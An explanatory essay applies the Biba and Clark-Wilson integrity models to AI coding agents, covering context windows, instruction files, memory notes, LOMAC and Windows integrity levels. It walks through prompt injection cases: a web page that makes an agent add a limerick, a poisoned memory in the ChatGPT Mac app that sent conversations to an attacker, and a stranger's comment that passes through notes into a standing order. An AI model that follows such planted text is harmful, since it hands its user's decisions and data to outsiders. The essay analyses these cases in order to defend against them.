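# Biba and Clark-Wilson integrity models applied to the instructions and notes of AI agents

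## What an AI agent reads, what it writes, and what integrity means

The Biba and Clark-Wilson models are sets of computer security rules for protecting trusted data against corruption by less trusted data. Kenneth Biba's 1977 model ranks programs and data by how far people trust them, and restricts how information may pass between ranks. David Clark and David Wilson's 1987 model is based on business practice and allows only certified procedures to change the records that matter. Researchers have begun to apply these models to AI agents, which act on their users' orders while reading a great deal of text written by strangers. For instance, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) sorts a group of recent defences for agents by the classical principles behind them, including Biba's. It notes that others had already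 looked at agents this way.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program turns some of its output into actions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing as AI models working with computer systems on a user's behalf by calling tools in a loop. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a web search, a file reader or a command line.

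*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, a coding agent made by Bolin's employer, OpenAI. The program first assembles a prompt from the user's request and other text, and sends it to the model. If the model outputs a reply to the user, the loop ends. Otherwise it outputs a tool call, a short piece of text that names a tool and gives its inputs (for example, a command to list the files in a folder). The model cannot run the command itself, so the program runs it, appends the result to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model, which produces either a reply or another tool call.

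Anthropic, which makes a rival agent called Claude Code, gives an example in four turns. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. On the first turn, the model produces a call to run the tests, and the program runs them and appends the output, which lists three failures. On the second, the model calls for the contents of the faulty file and its test file. On the third, it produces an edit and a call to rerun the tests, which now all pass. On the fourth, it reports the fix in a plain sentence with no tool call, so the loop stops.

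The context window is all the text that the model receives when it produces its next output. (Bolin uses the term for the maximum size of that text, which is also common.) Text ordinarily stays in the window between turns. In Codex, each prompt within a turn of conversation begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A sentence that arrived from a web page after the third tool call is still there after the fortieth.

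When a long session fills the model's context window, Codex and Claude Code compact the conversation by replacing older messages with something shorter. In an early version of Codex's compaction, the model wrote a summary and the program put it at the start of the new prompt. Such a summary could restate a stranger's remark in the model's own words, with nothing to show where it came from.

### Who can write into the context window

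An agent at work has text in its context window from several channels, and different people can write to each.

| Channel | Who can write to it | When it enters the context window |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The company behind the model or the agent | At the start of the prompt |
| Instruction file | The user, colleagues who share the project, an administrator; the agent too, if the user asks | Usually when a session starts |
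| User's message | The user, and anyone whose text the user pastes in | When the user sends it |
| Tool results, including web pages | Whoever wrote the page, email, file or comment that the tool fetched | After each tool call |
| Notes | The agent; the user can edit them | When a later session starts, or when the agent opens them |

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks such channels explicitly. Every message carries a role that shows where it came from. The application sets the role, so the model cannot give its own text a higher rank. OpenAI's system messages outrank messages from developers who build on its models, and developers' messages outrank users' messages. Tool results, the model's own earlier messages and text quoted inside a message have no authority, so the model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to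 them. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully behave this way.

Instruction files, which are harder to classify, contain standing instructions that people have written or approved and that the agent loads when it starts. Codex looks for files named AGENTS.md, and OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* gives a typical entry, which is to always run the tests after modifying certain files. Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md and delivers it as a user message, in the same role as something the user typed. But the user may not have written it, because teams share these files through version control, the system that records changes to a project's code, and a colleague's edit reaches everybody. When a project's CLAUDE.md first imports a file from outside the project's folder, Claude Code asks the user for approval, to protect against what other people may have committed.

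Anthropic describes the file's contents as context, with no guarantee of strict compliance, so the file does not bind the agent the way a setting binds ordinary software. To block an action whatever the model outputs, Anthropic recommends a separate small program that runs outside the model.

Narisetty and colleagues rank the user's own message, apparently the safest channel, as high in integrity. They also repeat the programmer Simon Willison's warning that someone can trick a user into pasting in a stranger's text, which would then be wrongly ranked as high in integrity.

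Notes are text that an agent writes to storage and may read in a later session; vendors usually call them memory. Claude Code keeps them by default when it runs on a user's own machine. At the start of each conversation it loads an index of its notes, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, and opens the longer files when it needs them. The notes stay until the user or the agent edits or deletes them. According to the *Memories* page of OpenAI's Codex documentation, Codex keeps notes only if the user turns the feature on, and generates them in the background from earlier conversations. An optional setting excludes any conversation that used web search or certain outside tools. If a rule must always apply, OpenAI advises users to put it in AGENTS.md or another document stored with the project.

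An agent's notes can repeat anything the agent has read, which is presumably why a user might want that setting. Narisetty and colleagues count saved memory as untrusted, along with web pages, emails and tool results. They do not name instruction files, but their list of untrusted channels includes the contents of files in general, which would cover them. An instruction file differs from other files because a person wrote or approved its contents, and this remains true only as long as nobody else can change it.

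### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page about growing tomatoes, and the page contains a line telling AI systems to finish with a limerick. The agent returns a decent summary followed by a limerick about tomatoes. The limerick does no harm, but whoever wrote the page has made a decision that belonged to the user. The agent received the request and the page in one stream of text, and the model followed the line in the page as if it were part of the request.

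An agent that ignored everything it read during a task would be of little use. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation changes an agent's behaviour by design, since the agent has to learn from it how to use the tool. They also describe an agent asked to summarise an entry in a project's issue list. The agent finds that the entry depends on another one and summarises both, which the user would probably welcome. They distinguish this from an attack by the source of the text that changed the agent's behaviour and by the size of the change.

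*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) requires every action of the agent to be caused by an instruction from an authenticated user. The user can still delegate. For example, telling the agent to follow a recipe authorises only the steps in that recipe. The same line of text can therefore be an injection in one session and a legitimate order in another, depending on what the user asked for, so a filter that looks only at the wording cannot tell which it is.

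### Integrity and confidentiality

Confidentiality concerns who can read something, while integrity concerns whether anyone has changed it improperly. A railway timetable on a station wall is not confidential, but its integrity matters to passengers. The limerick was a failure of integrity alone, because the agent did something its user had not asked for but no secret got out.

For agents, integrity has to cover actions as well as data. Narisetty and colleagues list two things to protect: the integrity of consequential actions, such as payments, emails and file changes, and the confidentiality of any data the agent can reach.

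Christodorescu and colleagues describe a case in which the ChatGPT app for Mac computers saved text from an untrusted document or website as a memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to a server an attacker controlled. In their analysis, the case breached two principles, one about tampering with the trusted part of a system and one about the flow of information. In the older vocabulary, the false memory was a loss of integrity, which led to a loss of confidentiality when the app sent out the conversations. A defence that only watched for secrets leaving the machine would not have detected the false memory when it was saved.

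Integrity can also fail when the untrusted text contains no instruction. Qu and colleagues give the example of an agent that reviews scientific papers and reads, in one of them, that leading experts regard the paper as the best work in its field. The sentence orders nothing, but the review comes out too favourable. They write the condition that the agent has broken as

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d).

Here q is the user's request, d is the untrusted material the agent must read, and J(q, d) is the agent's decision. The symbol δ is an addition to that material that does not change the correct answer, such as a boast about the paper, and ⊕ marks its insertion. The equation requires the decision to be the same with the addition as without it. This is harder to check than to state, because the checker must already know which additions leave the correct answer unchanged. Qu and colleagues also observe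 that defences that restrict tool calls do not enforce the condition. An agent can give a bad paper a high mark without making a forbidden call.

### Subject, object and label

The classical models divide a computer system into subjects, which are active programs, and objects, which are the data those programs read or change. Each subject and object has a label that records its integrity level, meaning how far people trust it to be free of corruption. Two levels, high and low, are enough for most purposes.

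For an agent, the files, web pages and comments are plainly objects, but the subject could be the model, the program around it, or one session of the two working together. A session is the most convenient choice because Claude Code begins each one with a fresh context window, and the text in that window is a fair record of what could have influenced the agent since. Notes are hard to classify under any of these choices, because they are objects in storage but become part of the text that steers the subject once a later session loads them.

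Integrity levels also differ from the levels of authority in OpenAI's *Model Spec*. Authority determines which of two conflicting instructions an agent follows, while integrity is about trust in the content, whether or not it contains an instruction. For example, a central bank's table of exchange rates can have high integrity but no authority to instruct the agent.

### A bug report, a notes file and a standing order

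For example, the maintainer of a small open-source library that converts dates between calendars might write an instruction file for a coding agent. One line tells the agent to run all the tests before saving any change to the project. The maintainer trusts this file, so its integrity label is high. Comments on the project's bug reports have a low label because anyone on the internet can post them. The agent's notes file also has a low label because the agent may copy anything into it.

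1. The agent starts a session and reads the instruction file (high).
2. The maintainer asks it to look into a bug report. The agent fetches the report and with it a comment from a stranger (low), who remarks that the slow tests have been broken for months and that everyone on the project skips them.
3. The agent writes in its notes file (low) that this project skips the slow tests. The session ends.
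4. A week later the maintainer starts a new session on some other task. The agent reads the instruction file again, and then its notes.
5. The agent finds that the two disagree. It proposes a change to the instruction file, so that the line about tests asks only for the fast ones.

The stranger may have been lying, or may simply have been thinking of a different project. The comment gave no order.

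Products on the market already support steps like these. Anthropic says the notes Claude Code keeps include decisions about a project that the agent cannot work out from the code, and the stranger's remark looks very much like one. Claude Code also has a command that checks instruction files for outdated or conflicting content and proposes edits, which it makes only if the user asks.

Reading trusted orders and writing untrusted notes break no classical integrity rule. Biba's model is meant to stop information from moving from a low integrity level to a high one, and in both of these steps it moves from high to low. Yet by the end of the sequence, a stranger's remark needs only one approval to become a standing order that the agent will load in every later session.

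## Biba's three policies of 1977 and their use in operating systems

Biba proposed three sets of rules, and how far the stranger's remark about slow tests would get depends on which set is in force. Textbooks tend to present only one. Young notes in *Modeling Integrity*, a lecture for students at the University of Texas at Austin, that the name "Biba model" usually refers to strict integrity, under which a program may neither read data below its own level nor write data above it. Biba's report also contains the low-water mark policy, under which a program that reads less trusted data drops to the level of that data, and the ring policy, which lets a program read anything and restricts only what it may change.

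Biba wrote *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) at the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, for the US Air Force. The report was part of a project to build a secure version of Multics, an operating system that let many users share one machine. The military already had formal rules about who could read classified information, but Biba argued that a label meant for secrecy could not also control who changed the data. His example is a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs need to read it, so it cannot be secret, but logistics planning in a national emergency depends on it, so hardly anyone should be able to alter it. Biba therefore gave data an integrity level separate from its security level.

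Biba divided attacks that corrupt a program into direct and indirect ones. Among people, stabbing someone is a direct attack and poisoning their food is an indirect one. On a computer, a direct attack writes into another program's data, while an indirect attack supplies bad data or a bad subroutine for the victim to use. A stranger would attack the coding agent directly by editing the maintainer's instruction file, and indirectly by posting a comment that leads the agent to edit the file. All of Biba's policies block direct attacks, but they differ in how they handle indirect ones.

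### Subjects, objects and kinds of access

Biba's model has a set S of subjects, a set O of objects and a set I of integrity levels. A function il gives every subject and object its level, so il(s) is the level of subject s, and the relation ≤ orders the levels.

In the military version, a level consists of a class, such as SECRET, and a set of compartments, such as logistics or budget control. The class reflects how much damage an unauthorised change could do to national security. Two levels with different compartments may be incomparable, meaning that neither is less than or equal to the other. For any two levels x and y, min{x, y} is the greatest level at or below both. If the only levels are high and low, it is the lower of the two.

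A subject can do three things:

- **Observe.** A subject observes an object when it tests the information there and can end up in a different state as a result. Biba counts executing a program as observing it, because the subject gets its instructions by reading the file.
- **Modify.** A subject modifies an object when it changes the object in a way that a later observer could detect.
- **Invoke.** A subject invokes another subject when it asks it for a service. The request affects the state of the subject that receives it, so Biba treats invoking as a special case of modifying.

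Biba's treatment of execution as a form of observation suits agents fairly well, since an agent that loads an instruction file observes it whether the file contains facts or orders. His distinction between observing and invoking is harder to apply, because a language model may treat a sentence it reads as a request for service.

### The axioms

Each axiom except A3.1 gives a condition for allowing an access. A3.1 changes the subject's level after the access. In the table, s is a subject, o is an object, s₁ is a subject that invokes s₂, and il′(s) is the level of s immediately after it observes o.

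| Policy | When s observes o | When s modifies o | When s₁ invokes s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-water mark | No condition, but il′(s) = min{il(s), il(o)} (A3.1) | il(o) ≤ il(s) (A3.2) | il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁) (A3.3) |
| Ring | No condition, and il(s) stays the same | il(o) ≤ il(s) (A3.4) | il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁) (A3.5) |
| Strict integrity | il(s) ≤ il(o) (A3.6) | il(o) ≤ il(s) (A3.7) | il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁) (A3.8) |

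All three policies set the same conditions on modifying and invoking. Without the condition on invoking, an agent at the low level could ask a fresh agent at the high level to edit the instruction file for it.

The invocation rule also means that a call can return an answer only between subjects at the same level. Biba points out that such a call takes two invocations, one in each direction, so each subject must be at or below the other's level. A high agent could send a low helper to read a web page, but the helper could not call back with what it found. The helper could leave the answer in a low file. The high agent could read that file freely under the ring policy, would fall to the low level by reading it under the low-water mark policy, and could not read it at all under strict integrity.

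Lecture slides from Purdue University explain the policies by how much trust in the subject each requires. The ring policy assumes that subjects handle their inputs correctly. The low-water mark policy assumes that a subject introduces no bad information of its own, but that its sources may contaminate it.

### The theorem on information transfer paths

Biba proved that the low-water mark policy stops indirect attacks however many steps they take. He defined an information transfer path as a chain of accesses. Subject s₁ observes object o₁ and modifies o₂, then s₂ observes o₂ and modifies o₃, and so on until sₙ modifies oₙ₊₁. His theorem T3.1 states that if such a path exists under the low-water mark policy, then

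il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(o₁).

So information can reach only objects at or below the level where it started. The proof assumes that accesses happen one at a time and that each subject observes before it modifies. For any link k in the chain:

1. Subject sₖ observes oₖ. By A3.1, its level afterwards is at most il(oₖ).
2. Subject sₖ then modifies oₖ₊₁. By A3.2, il(oₖ₊₁) is at most the level that sₖ has by then. Anything else sₖ has read in the meantime can only have lowered that level further.
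3. Therefore il(oₖ₊₁) ≤ il(oₖ). Joining the links from k = 1 to k = n gives the theorem.

Biba's own version tracks the minimum level along the whole path and reaches the same result.

In the date library example, o₁ is the stranger's comment, o₂ is the notes file and o₃ is the instruction file. The subjects s₁ and s₂ are the two sessions, a week apart. A completed path would require high ≤ low, which is false, so the system must refuse one of the accesses. More sessions and notes files would not change this, as long as each file keeps its label in storage.

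Strict integrity has a matching theorem with a shorter proof. A3.6 and A3.7 together give il(oₖ₊₁) ≤ il(sₖ) ≤ il(oₖ) at every link. The ring policy has no such theorem because it does not restrict observing, so a high-integrity subject may read a low-integrity object and then write to a high-integrity one.

### The example agent under each policy

Biba wrote about programs on a shared military computer, so applying his policies to a coding agent extends his work. In the table, each session is a subject that starts at the high level.

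| Step | Low-water mark | Strict integrity | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the instruction file (high) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Read the stranger's comment (low) | Yes, but the agent falls to low | No | Yes, but the agent must validate the comment itself |
| 3. Write to the notes (low) | Yes | Yes, but it has no comment to record | Yes |
| 4. In a new session, read the instruction file (high), then the notes (low) | Yes to both, but the agent falls to low at the notes | Yes to the file, no to the notes | Yes to both, but the agent must validate the notes itself |
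| 5. Change the instruction file (high) | No | Yes, but no stranger's text has reached the agent | Yes, even if the stranger's remark is the reason |

The low-water mark policy lets the agent investigate the bug and stops it only at the last step. The second session is a new subject, so it starts at high integrity, but it drops to low as soon as it opens the notes. Because the notes are labeled low, the comment's effect carries over from the first session to the second.

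Under strict integrity, the agent can write its notes but never read them. The maintainer could label the notes high so that a high session can read them back. This is safe because a high session never reads anything low under this policy. For the same reason, it still could not read the bug report. The maintainer would need to start a separate low session for that, which could read everything but change only low files.

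The ring policy allows every step in the example. Biba said that a subject under this policy must have internal controls to validate what it reads, and that somebody must verify the program to make sure those controls work. He was thinking of conventional software, where the check is code that a person can inspect. In the example, the check would be the language model's judgement of whether the stranger is right about the tests.

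### Lockouts, sinking labels and an audit

Although the low-water mark policy comes with a theorem, Biba thought it had "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice. The set of objects that a program may change can shrink each time it reads something, which makes the program hard to write. A program that reads the wrong file can lose the ability to change objects it needs for its work, and the only way to recover is to restart it.

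This would happen to the coding agent almost at once. The maintainer would probably label both the library's source code and the instruction file high. When the agent reads the bug report to fix the bug, its integrity level drops to low, and it can no longer change the code that contains the bug. Restarting the agent returns it to high but removes the report from its context window.

Biba also considered a variant that lowers the labels on objects. A subject may modify any object, which then takes the lower of its own level and the subject's. The agent isn't locked out and can fix the bug, but the source code becomes low. The next agent to read the code becomes low too, and so does whatever that agent changes. Biba warned that careless behaviour would eventually bring every subject and object down to the lowest level that anyone had touched. The variant makes improper changes visible but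 doesn't prevent them, and he judged it a poor fit for a computer system.

He did see a use for the same arithmetic as an audit. Each subject and object gets a second number, its current corruption level, written cl. It changes as follows:

- when s observes o, cl′(s) = min{cl(s), cl(o)};
- when s modifies o, cl′(o) = min{cl(s), cl(o)}.

An object's corruption level is the lowest integrity level of any information that could have been used to change it. The system records this level but does not refuse anything because of it. In the example, the low value passes from the comment to the first session, then to the notes, the second session and finally the instruction file. The maintainer would see that the file has a high integrity level but a low corruption level, and would know to check its recent edits.

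Because the definition includes the words "could have", the warning would be the same if the agent had read the comment, ignored it, and only corrected a spelling mistake in the instruction file. Biba noted that a detailed trace of which data a computation had used could refine the value. He recommended the audit only for places where users were generally well behaved, because it reports corruption only after it has happened.

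### Why Biba recommended strict integrity

Biba chose strict integrity for the programs of ordinary Multics users. He thought it gave as much protection against indirect attacks as was practicable, and a simple rule that applies everywhere is the easiest kind to certify. It also avoids the lockout, since a program that tries to read a low-integrity file is refused and continues at the same level. However, many files become unreadable to the program. Where that was too cumbersome, Biba suggested the ring policy, but warned that protection against indirect attacks would then depend on programming conventions and checks by users.

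Biba acknowledged that the protection strict integrity gives is only as good as the integrity levels that people assign from outside the system. He also noted that it does little to prevent accidents, because a program with enough privilege will sometimes make a bad change by mistake. Similarly, an agent that has never read text from an untrusted source could still damage the instruction file.

Biba also worked out that the policy requires every folder to have at least the integrity level of whatever it contains. A file's full name includes the names of all the folders above it, so a program that can rename one of those folders can make the name lead to a different file. This applies to agents too, because Codex and Claude Code find their instruction files by name and location. An agent that is not allowed to edit an instruction file, but can rename its folder and put another in its place,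 can do as much damage as one that can edit the file.

The policies in the table are mandatory, so users cannot change an object's protection once it is set. Biba compared them with access control lists, which users can edit to change who may use each file. On Multics, a program that could modify a folder could also give itself access to anything inside it. He concluded that nobody could say precisely where information might end up if a system relied on such lists alone.

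### LOMAC and the low-water mark in practice

The low-water mark policy eventually reached ordinary Linux machines. *LOMAC* (Fraser, 2000) presented a system of the same name for off-the-shelf computers, and a second paper titled *LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) described how it worked as a module that an administrator could load into an existing Linux system. Many earlier projects had added mandatory controls to Unix systems, but few people used them. Fraser thought the likely reason was the combined burden of incompatible software, extra administration and disrupted habits, so he set out to build a version that typical users would accept.

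LOMAC has two integrity levels, high for system programs, libraries and configuration files, and low for users' files and downloads. Files never change level, while processes (running programs) can fall but never rise. LOMAC treats a network connection as a low file, so a high process falls to low when it first receives data from the network. From then on it cannot change high files or signal high processes, even if it runs as root, the account that normally has full control of a Linux machine.

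Fraser acknowledged that LOMAC cannot distinguish a program corrupted by low-integrity data from one that has read the same data and still works properly, so it demotes both. Recent agent designs have revived the idea of a label that falls in this way, and they would have the same limitation. An agent's label would show that the agent had read the stranger's comment, but not whether the agent had believed it.

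Some programs could not work under these rules. One fetches a computer's network settings and rewrites configuration files on a remote server's instructions, which is the kind of change LOMAC is meant to prevent. Another copies log messages from low processes into the high system log. Fraser put both on a short list of trusted programs that LOMAC never demotes. He added the program that handles secure remote logins, because otherwise nobody could administer the machine remotely. If an attacker took over one of these programs while running at the high level, LOMAC would not stop the damage.

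The list also included a small tool for copying a low-integrity file into the high-integrity part of the system, presumably after an administrator had checked it. Downloaded software updates need a route like this. Biba's axioms don't provide one because none of them raises an integrity level. Clark and Wilson criticised this gap in 1987.

Fraser's evidence that people could tolerate LOMAC was an anecdote. He reinstalled it on the Linux workstation of his laboratory's chief scientist and forgot to tell him, and the scientist did not notice for 11 days. Fraser conceded that the scientist had used the machine only lightly in that time. In a test, compiling the Linux kernel took 3.1% longer with LOMAC. The prototype also had gaps. For example, a process could bypass it by mapping a file into memory and changing it there.

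An earlier version offered three levels, which also protected some of the users' own files. It was harder to use, because people had to run separate text editors for files at the middle and lowest levels and remember which editor to use for each. Fraser left the three-level scheme out of the later version. The maintainer of the date library would have a similar chore keeping one agent session for bug reports and another for trusted files.

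A harder problem with the low-water mark policy is self-revocation, in which a program loses its own permissions by reading something. Suppose a text editor opens a high-integrity file, reads a low-integrity one, and then tries to save its changes to the first. The system refuses, even though the editor had permission when it opened the file, and its programmer may never have planned for losing it. Sze, Mital and Sekar (2014) accept that falling labels are more usable than fixed ones but identify self-revocation as the drawback in *Towards more usable information flow policies for contemporary operating systems*.

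*Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)*, from Stony Brook University's Secure Systems Lab, describes a remedy. The system tracks which processes would lose permissions they still need and refuses to let them open the low-integrity file. The failure then happens when the program can handle it more gracefully. An agent editing its instruction file would be unable to fetch the comment, which it could report to the user, instead of failing to save the file later. The same page contrasts low-water mark policies with "Biba", meaning strict integrity, although both come from Biba's report.

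LOMAC later moved to FreeBSD, another Unix-like operating system. The module, *mac_lomac*, first appeared in FreeBSD 5.0, according to its manual page, and is still in the manual for version 15.0. It allows many more levels, numbered from 0 to 65,535. A process has a current level and a range within which it may move. When it reads something at a lower level, both its current level and the top of its range fall, so it cannot simply move back up. Depending on the administrator's settings, the system may also withdraw access to shared files that the process has already mapped into memory. A special label exempts a subject or object from the rules, for instance to let an administrator relabel anything on the machine.

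### Integrity levels in Windows

Microsoft considered a low-water mark for Windows Vista and decided against it. Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?* gives the reason, a version of self-revocation. A high process may have many high files open when it reads a low one and is demoted. If the system closes the high files, the program's behaviour changes significantly. If it leaves them open, other low processes may be able to tamper with the demoted program and reach the high files through it.

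Windows instead gives each process a level that does not change when the process reads. The main levels are low, medium, high and system. According to Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design*, an ordinary user's programs run at medium and an administrator's at high. A few programs with especially restricted rights, such as Internet Explorer in protected mode, run at low. By default, a process cannot write to objects above its own level but can read anything below that level.

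Microsoft says that Vista does not try to implement any of the classical models, though the company's blog post *Mandatory Integrity Control in Windows Vista* calls the mechanism a form of Biba's model. The ring policy is the closest of Biba's policies to Vista's mechanism, since levels stay fixed and the system restricts writing up but not reading down. Microsoft's design also relies on much the same assumption as the ring policy, that programs handling untrusted data will either run at a low level or verify the data before using it, and Windows does not check that they do.

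Low data does lower a process in one case, when a program starts another program. The new process takes the lower of the parent's level and the program file's level. In the blog post's example, an email attachment saved from the internet has a low label, so it runs at low and cannot overwrite the user's documents. It can still read them, because the default rule protects integrity and not confidentiality.

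This rule would not help the maintainer of the date library. A coding agent that an ordinary user starts on Windows would normally run at medium integrity, the same level as the user's own files. The agent reads the stranger's comment as text and does not run it as a program, so the agent stays at medium. The integrity mechanism would not stop it from reading the comment, writing the notes, reading them a week later and changing the instruction file.

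A Windows process can normally raise an object's integrity level no higher than its own. Microsoft defined a privilege for exceeding this limit, but no user has it by default, and no part of Vista used it.

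## Clark and Wilson's nine rules of 1987

David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, included the raising of integrity as an ordinary part of their model, which Biba's axioms do not. They presented the model in a paper in April 1987, and 38 specialists met for three days that October to test it. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) reprints the paper along with the workshop's criticisms and Clark and Wilson's comments on them.

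The US Department of Defense published criteria for secure computers in 1983, known as the Orange Book, which dealt mainly with keeping secrets. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worried more about fraud and error. A dishonest clerk may be allowed to see and change the accounts, so a rule about who can read or write the file does not stop the clerk from stealing.

### Double entry and separation of duty

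Clark and Wilson took their two main mechanisms from practices older than computers. The first is the well-formed transaction, which lets a user change data only in set ways that preserve its integrity. Their most formal example is double-entry bookkeeping, in which every change has two parts that balance each other.

Suppose a firm has $100 in cash and owes a supplier $40, so the remaining $60 belongs to its owners. Cash equals debts plus the owners' share, or 100 = 40 + 60. Paying the supplier reduces both the cash and the debt by $40, which leaves 60 = 0 + 60. If a clerk records the drop in cash but forgets to reduce the debt, the books will show 60 = 40 + 60, and anyone who balances them will notice. Bookkeepers also wrote in ink and corrected mistakes with new entries, so an erasure was a sign of fraud.

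However, books can balance even when they record events that never happened, so businesses also use separation of duty, which gives the parts of one operation to different people. In Clark and Wilson's example, a purchase has four parts: authorising the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice, and authorising the payment. Someone who could do all four could pay a company that doesn't exist for goods that never reached the warehouse, and the books would still balance. With a different person at each step, the records should match the warehouse unless some of those people conspire. A firm can make conspiracy riskier by choosing the people at random.

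The most basic version of separation of duty is that nobody who creates or certifies a transaction may carry it out.

These practices lead to a different kind of permission from Biba's. Under Biba's policies, a subject that may modify an object can write anything to it. Clark and Wilson instead permit a user to run particular programs on particular data, and those programs determine which changes the user can make.

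### The nine rules

The model divides data into two kinds. A constrained data item is data that the integrity policy covers, such as an account balance. An unconstrained data item is data outside the policy, such as anything a user types.

The model also has two kinds of procedure. A transformation procedure is a certified program that takes constrained data from one valid state to another, and is the formal version of a well-formed transaction. (UC Davis' *Outline for October 9, 2024* (2024) calls it a transaction procedure, as do some other courses.) An integrity verification procedure checks that all the constrained data is valid when the procedure runs. It corresponds to an audit in accounting, in which someone balances the books and compares them with the outside world.

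People carry out the certification rules in the table, C1 to C5, and the computer system applies the enforcement rules, E1 to E4. The examples illustrate how each rule might work in a firm's accounts.

| Rule | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Every verification procedure must properly check that all constrained data is valid when it runs | The year-end check detects unbalanced books |
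| C2 | Someone must certify that each transformation procedure takes valid data to valid data, and list the constrained data it may work on | A security officer certifies the payment program for the cash and debt accounts |
| C3 | Someone must certify that the permissions in E2 separate duties properly | No clerk can both order goods and authorise the payment |
| C4 | Every transformation procedure must write enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did | The payment program logs the clerk, the amount and both accounts |
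| C5 | A transformation procedure that takes unconstrained data must make a valid change or no change, whatever that data contains | The payment program rejects an amount with letters in it |
| E1 | The system must allow only certified transformation procedures to change constrained data, and only the data listed for each under C2 | A clerk cannot open the accounts in a text editor and change them |
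| E2 | The system must keep a list of which users may run which procedures on which constrained data, and refuse everything else | One clerk may run the payment program on the accounts of one branch |
| E3 | The system must authenticate every user who tries to run a transformation procedure | The clerk logs in with a password |
| E4 | Only someone authorised to certify a procedure or data item may change its permission lists, and that person may not run the procedure | The officer who certifies the payment program cannot pay anyone with it |

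Rule E2 produces permissions with three parts. UT Austin's *The Clark-Wilson Model* writes them as

(user, TP, {CDI set}),

where TP is the transformation procedure and the CDI set is the constrained data that it may use on that user's behalf. A list of these triples already contains the information that E1 needs. Clark and Wilson kept both rules because E1 protects the internal consistency of the data, while E2 is about its match with the outside world.

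Clark and Wilson wanted as few certification rules as possible, because certifying a program is complicated and error-prone, and someone has to repeat it after every change. The word "certification" caused confusion because the Orange Book used it for one particular process. In their comments after the workshop, they explained that they had meant any method, acceptable in its setting, of making sure that a procedure works correctly.

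### The induction argument

Clark and Wilson argued that a system that starts in a valid state stays in one. Let V be the set of valid states of all the constrained data, σ₀ the starting state, and T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ the transformation procedures that then run in order.

1. A verification procedure confirms that σ₀ is in V.
2. By C2, each procedure takes valid states to valid states. If σ is in V, then Tₖ(σ) is in V.
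3. By E1, nothing except these procedures changes the constrained data. The state after the k-th procedure is therefore σₖ = Tₖ(σₖ₋₁).
4. Since σ₀ is in V, so is σ₁, and then σ₂, and so on up to σₙ.

The argument also requires the procedures to run one at a time, or to have the same effect as if they did. Halfway through the $40 payment, the books do not balance. A second procedure that starts at that moment would start from an invalid state, which its certificate does not cover.

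The first step can be trivial, because an empty system has no corrupt data. Clark and Wilson still wanted verification procedures to run periodically, much as firms with careful bookkeepers balance their books every year. They agreed with a comment that the model needs these checks only because nobody entirely trusts the rest of it, and added that a serious check has to include the outside world, for instance by counting the stock.

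The workshop's assurance group, which considered how anyone could gain confidence in such a system, strongly doubted the induction. Its members thought the paper used "valid" in two ways, applying it to the few data items a procedure touches when certifying that procedure, but to all the data together in the conclusion. They also pointed out that if "valid" means only that the books balance, users can corrupt the accounts however they like as long as every change balances.

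The induction is sound if V describes the whole system and every certificate refers to V. It is hard to define V so that it is strong enough to be useful and precise enough to certify. For an agent's instruction file, "the file names one test command from this list" is precise, but nobody could certify a program against the more useful condition "the file contains only good advice".

### The objection to Biba

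Clark and Wilson's model has two integrity levels, with constrained data at the high level and unconstrained data at the low one. Clark and Wilson objected that Biba's model allowed only a security officer or a trusted process to move data from low to high, a restriction they called "clearly unrealistic". They argued that data input is the most common thing a system does, so it should not depend on a mechanism essentially outside the security model.

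Clark and Wilson's summary of Biba describes the low-water mark policy, but the objection applies equally to strict integrity. The ring policy does let a program use low data to change high data, but none of its axioms requires the program to validate the low data first.

Rule C5 makes that validation part of the model. Endorsement means raising the integrity of data by an authorised act, and C5 allows it through a procedure that someone has certified for every possible input. People still have to trust the certifier, but the certifier examines one procedure, which can then process a million entries. Biba's security officer would have to consider each entry.

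The assurance group thought C5 unnecessary because C2 already requires every procedure to produce valid data. C5 is logically redundant, but it reminds certifiers to test inputs that an attacker might choose. A certifier who thinks only about C2 may test only the inputs that users normally provide.

Theodore Lee, of the company Trusted Information Systems, replied that a modest extension of Biba's model could enforce all nine rules. In his paper, which Katzke and Ruthberg include, a label is a set of categories, each naming a type of protected data. A subject s has two labels. The first, v-min(s), sets the minimum label for what s may read, and the second, a-max(s), sets the maximum label for what it may change. For an object o, the conditions are:

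- s may write o if label(o) ⊆ a-max(s);
- s may read o if v-min(s) ⊆ label(o) or a-max(s) ⊆ label(o).

The symbol ⊆ means that every category in the first set is also in the second. An ordinary subject's two labels are the same, so the conditions reduce to Biba's strict integrity. Lee calls a subject with different labels partially trusted. For example, a procedure with v-min = {notes} and a-max = {instructions} could read an agent's notes and write to its instruction file, but it could not change source code that has its own category.

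Another group at the workshop accepted that Lee's scheme would probably work, but saw little use in forcing one model into the other's framework. Lee's scheme does weaken Clark and Wilson's criticism. Biba's original axioms don't allow for endorsement, but a label system can if it includes partially trusted subjects. In either case, someone must still certify the procedure that does the endorsing.

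### Promoting a note to the instruction file

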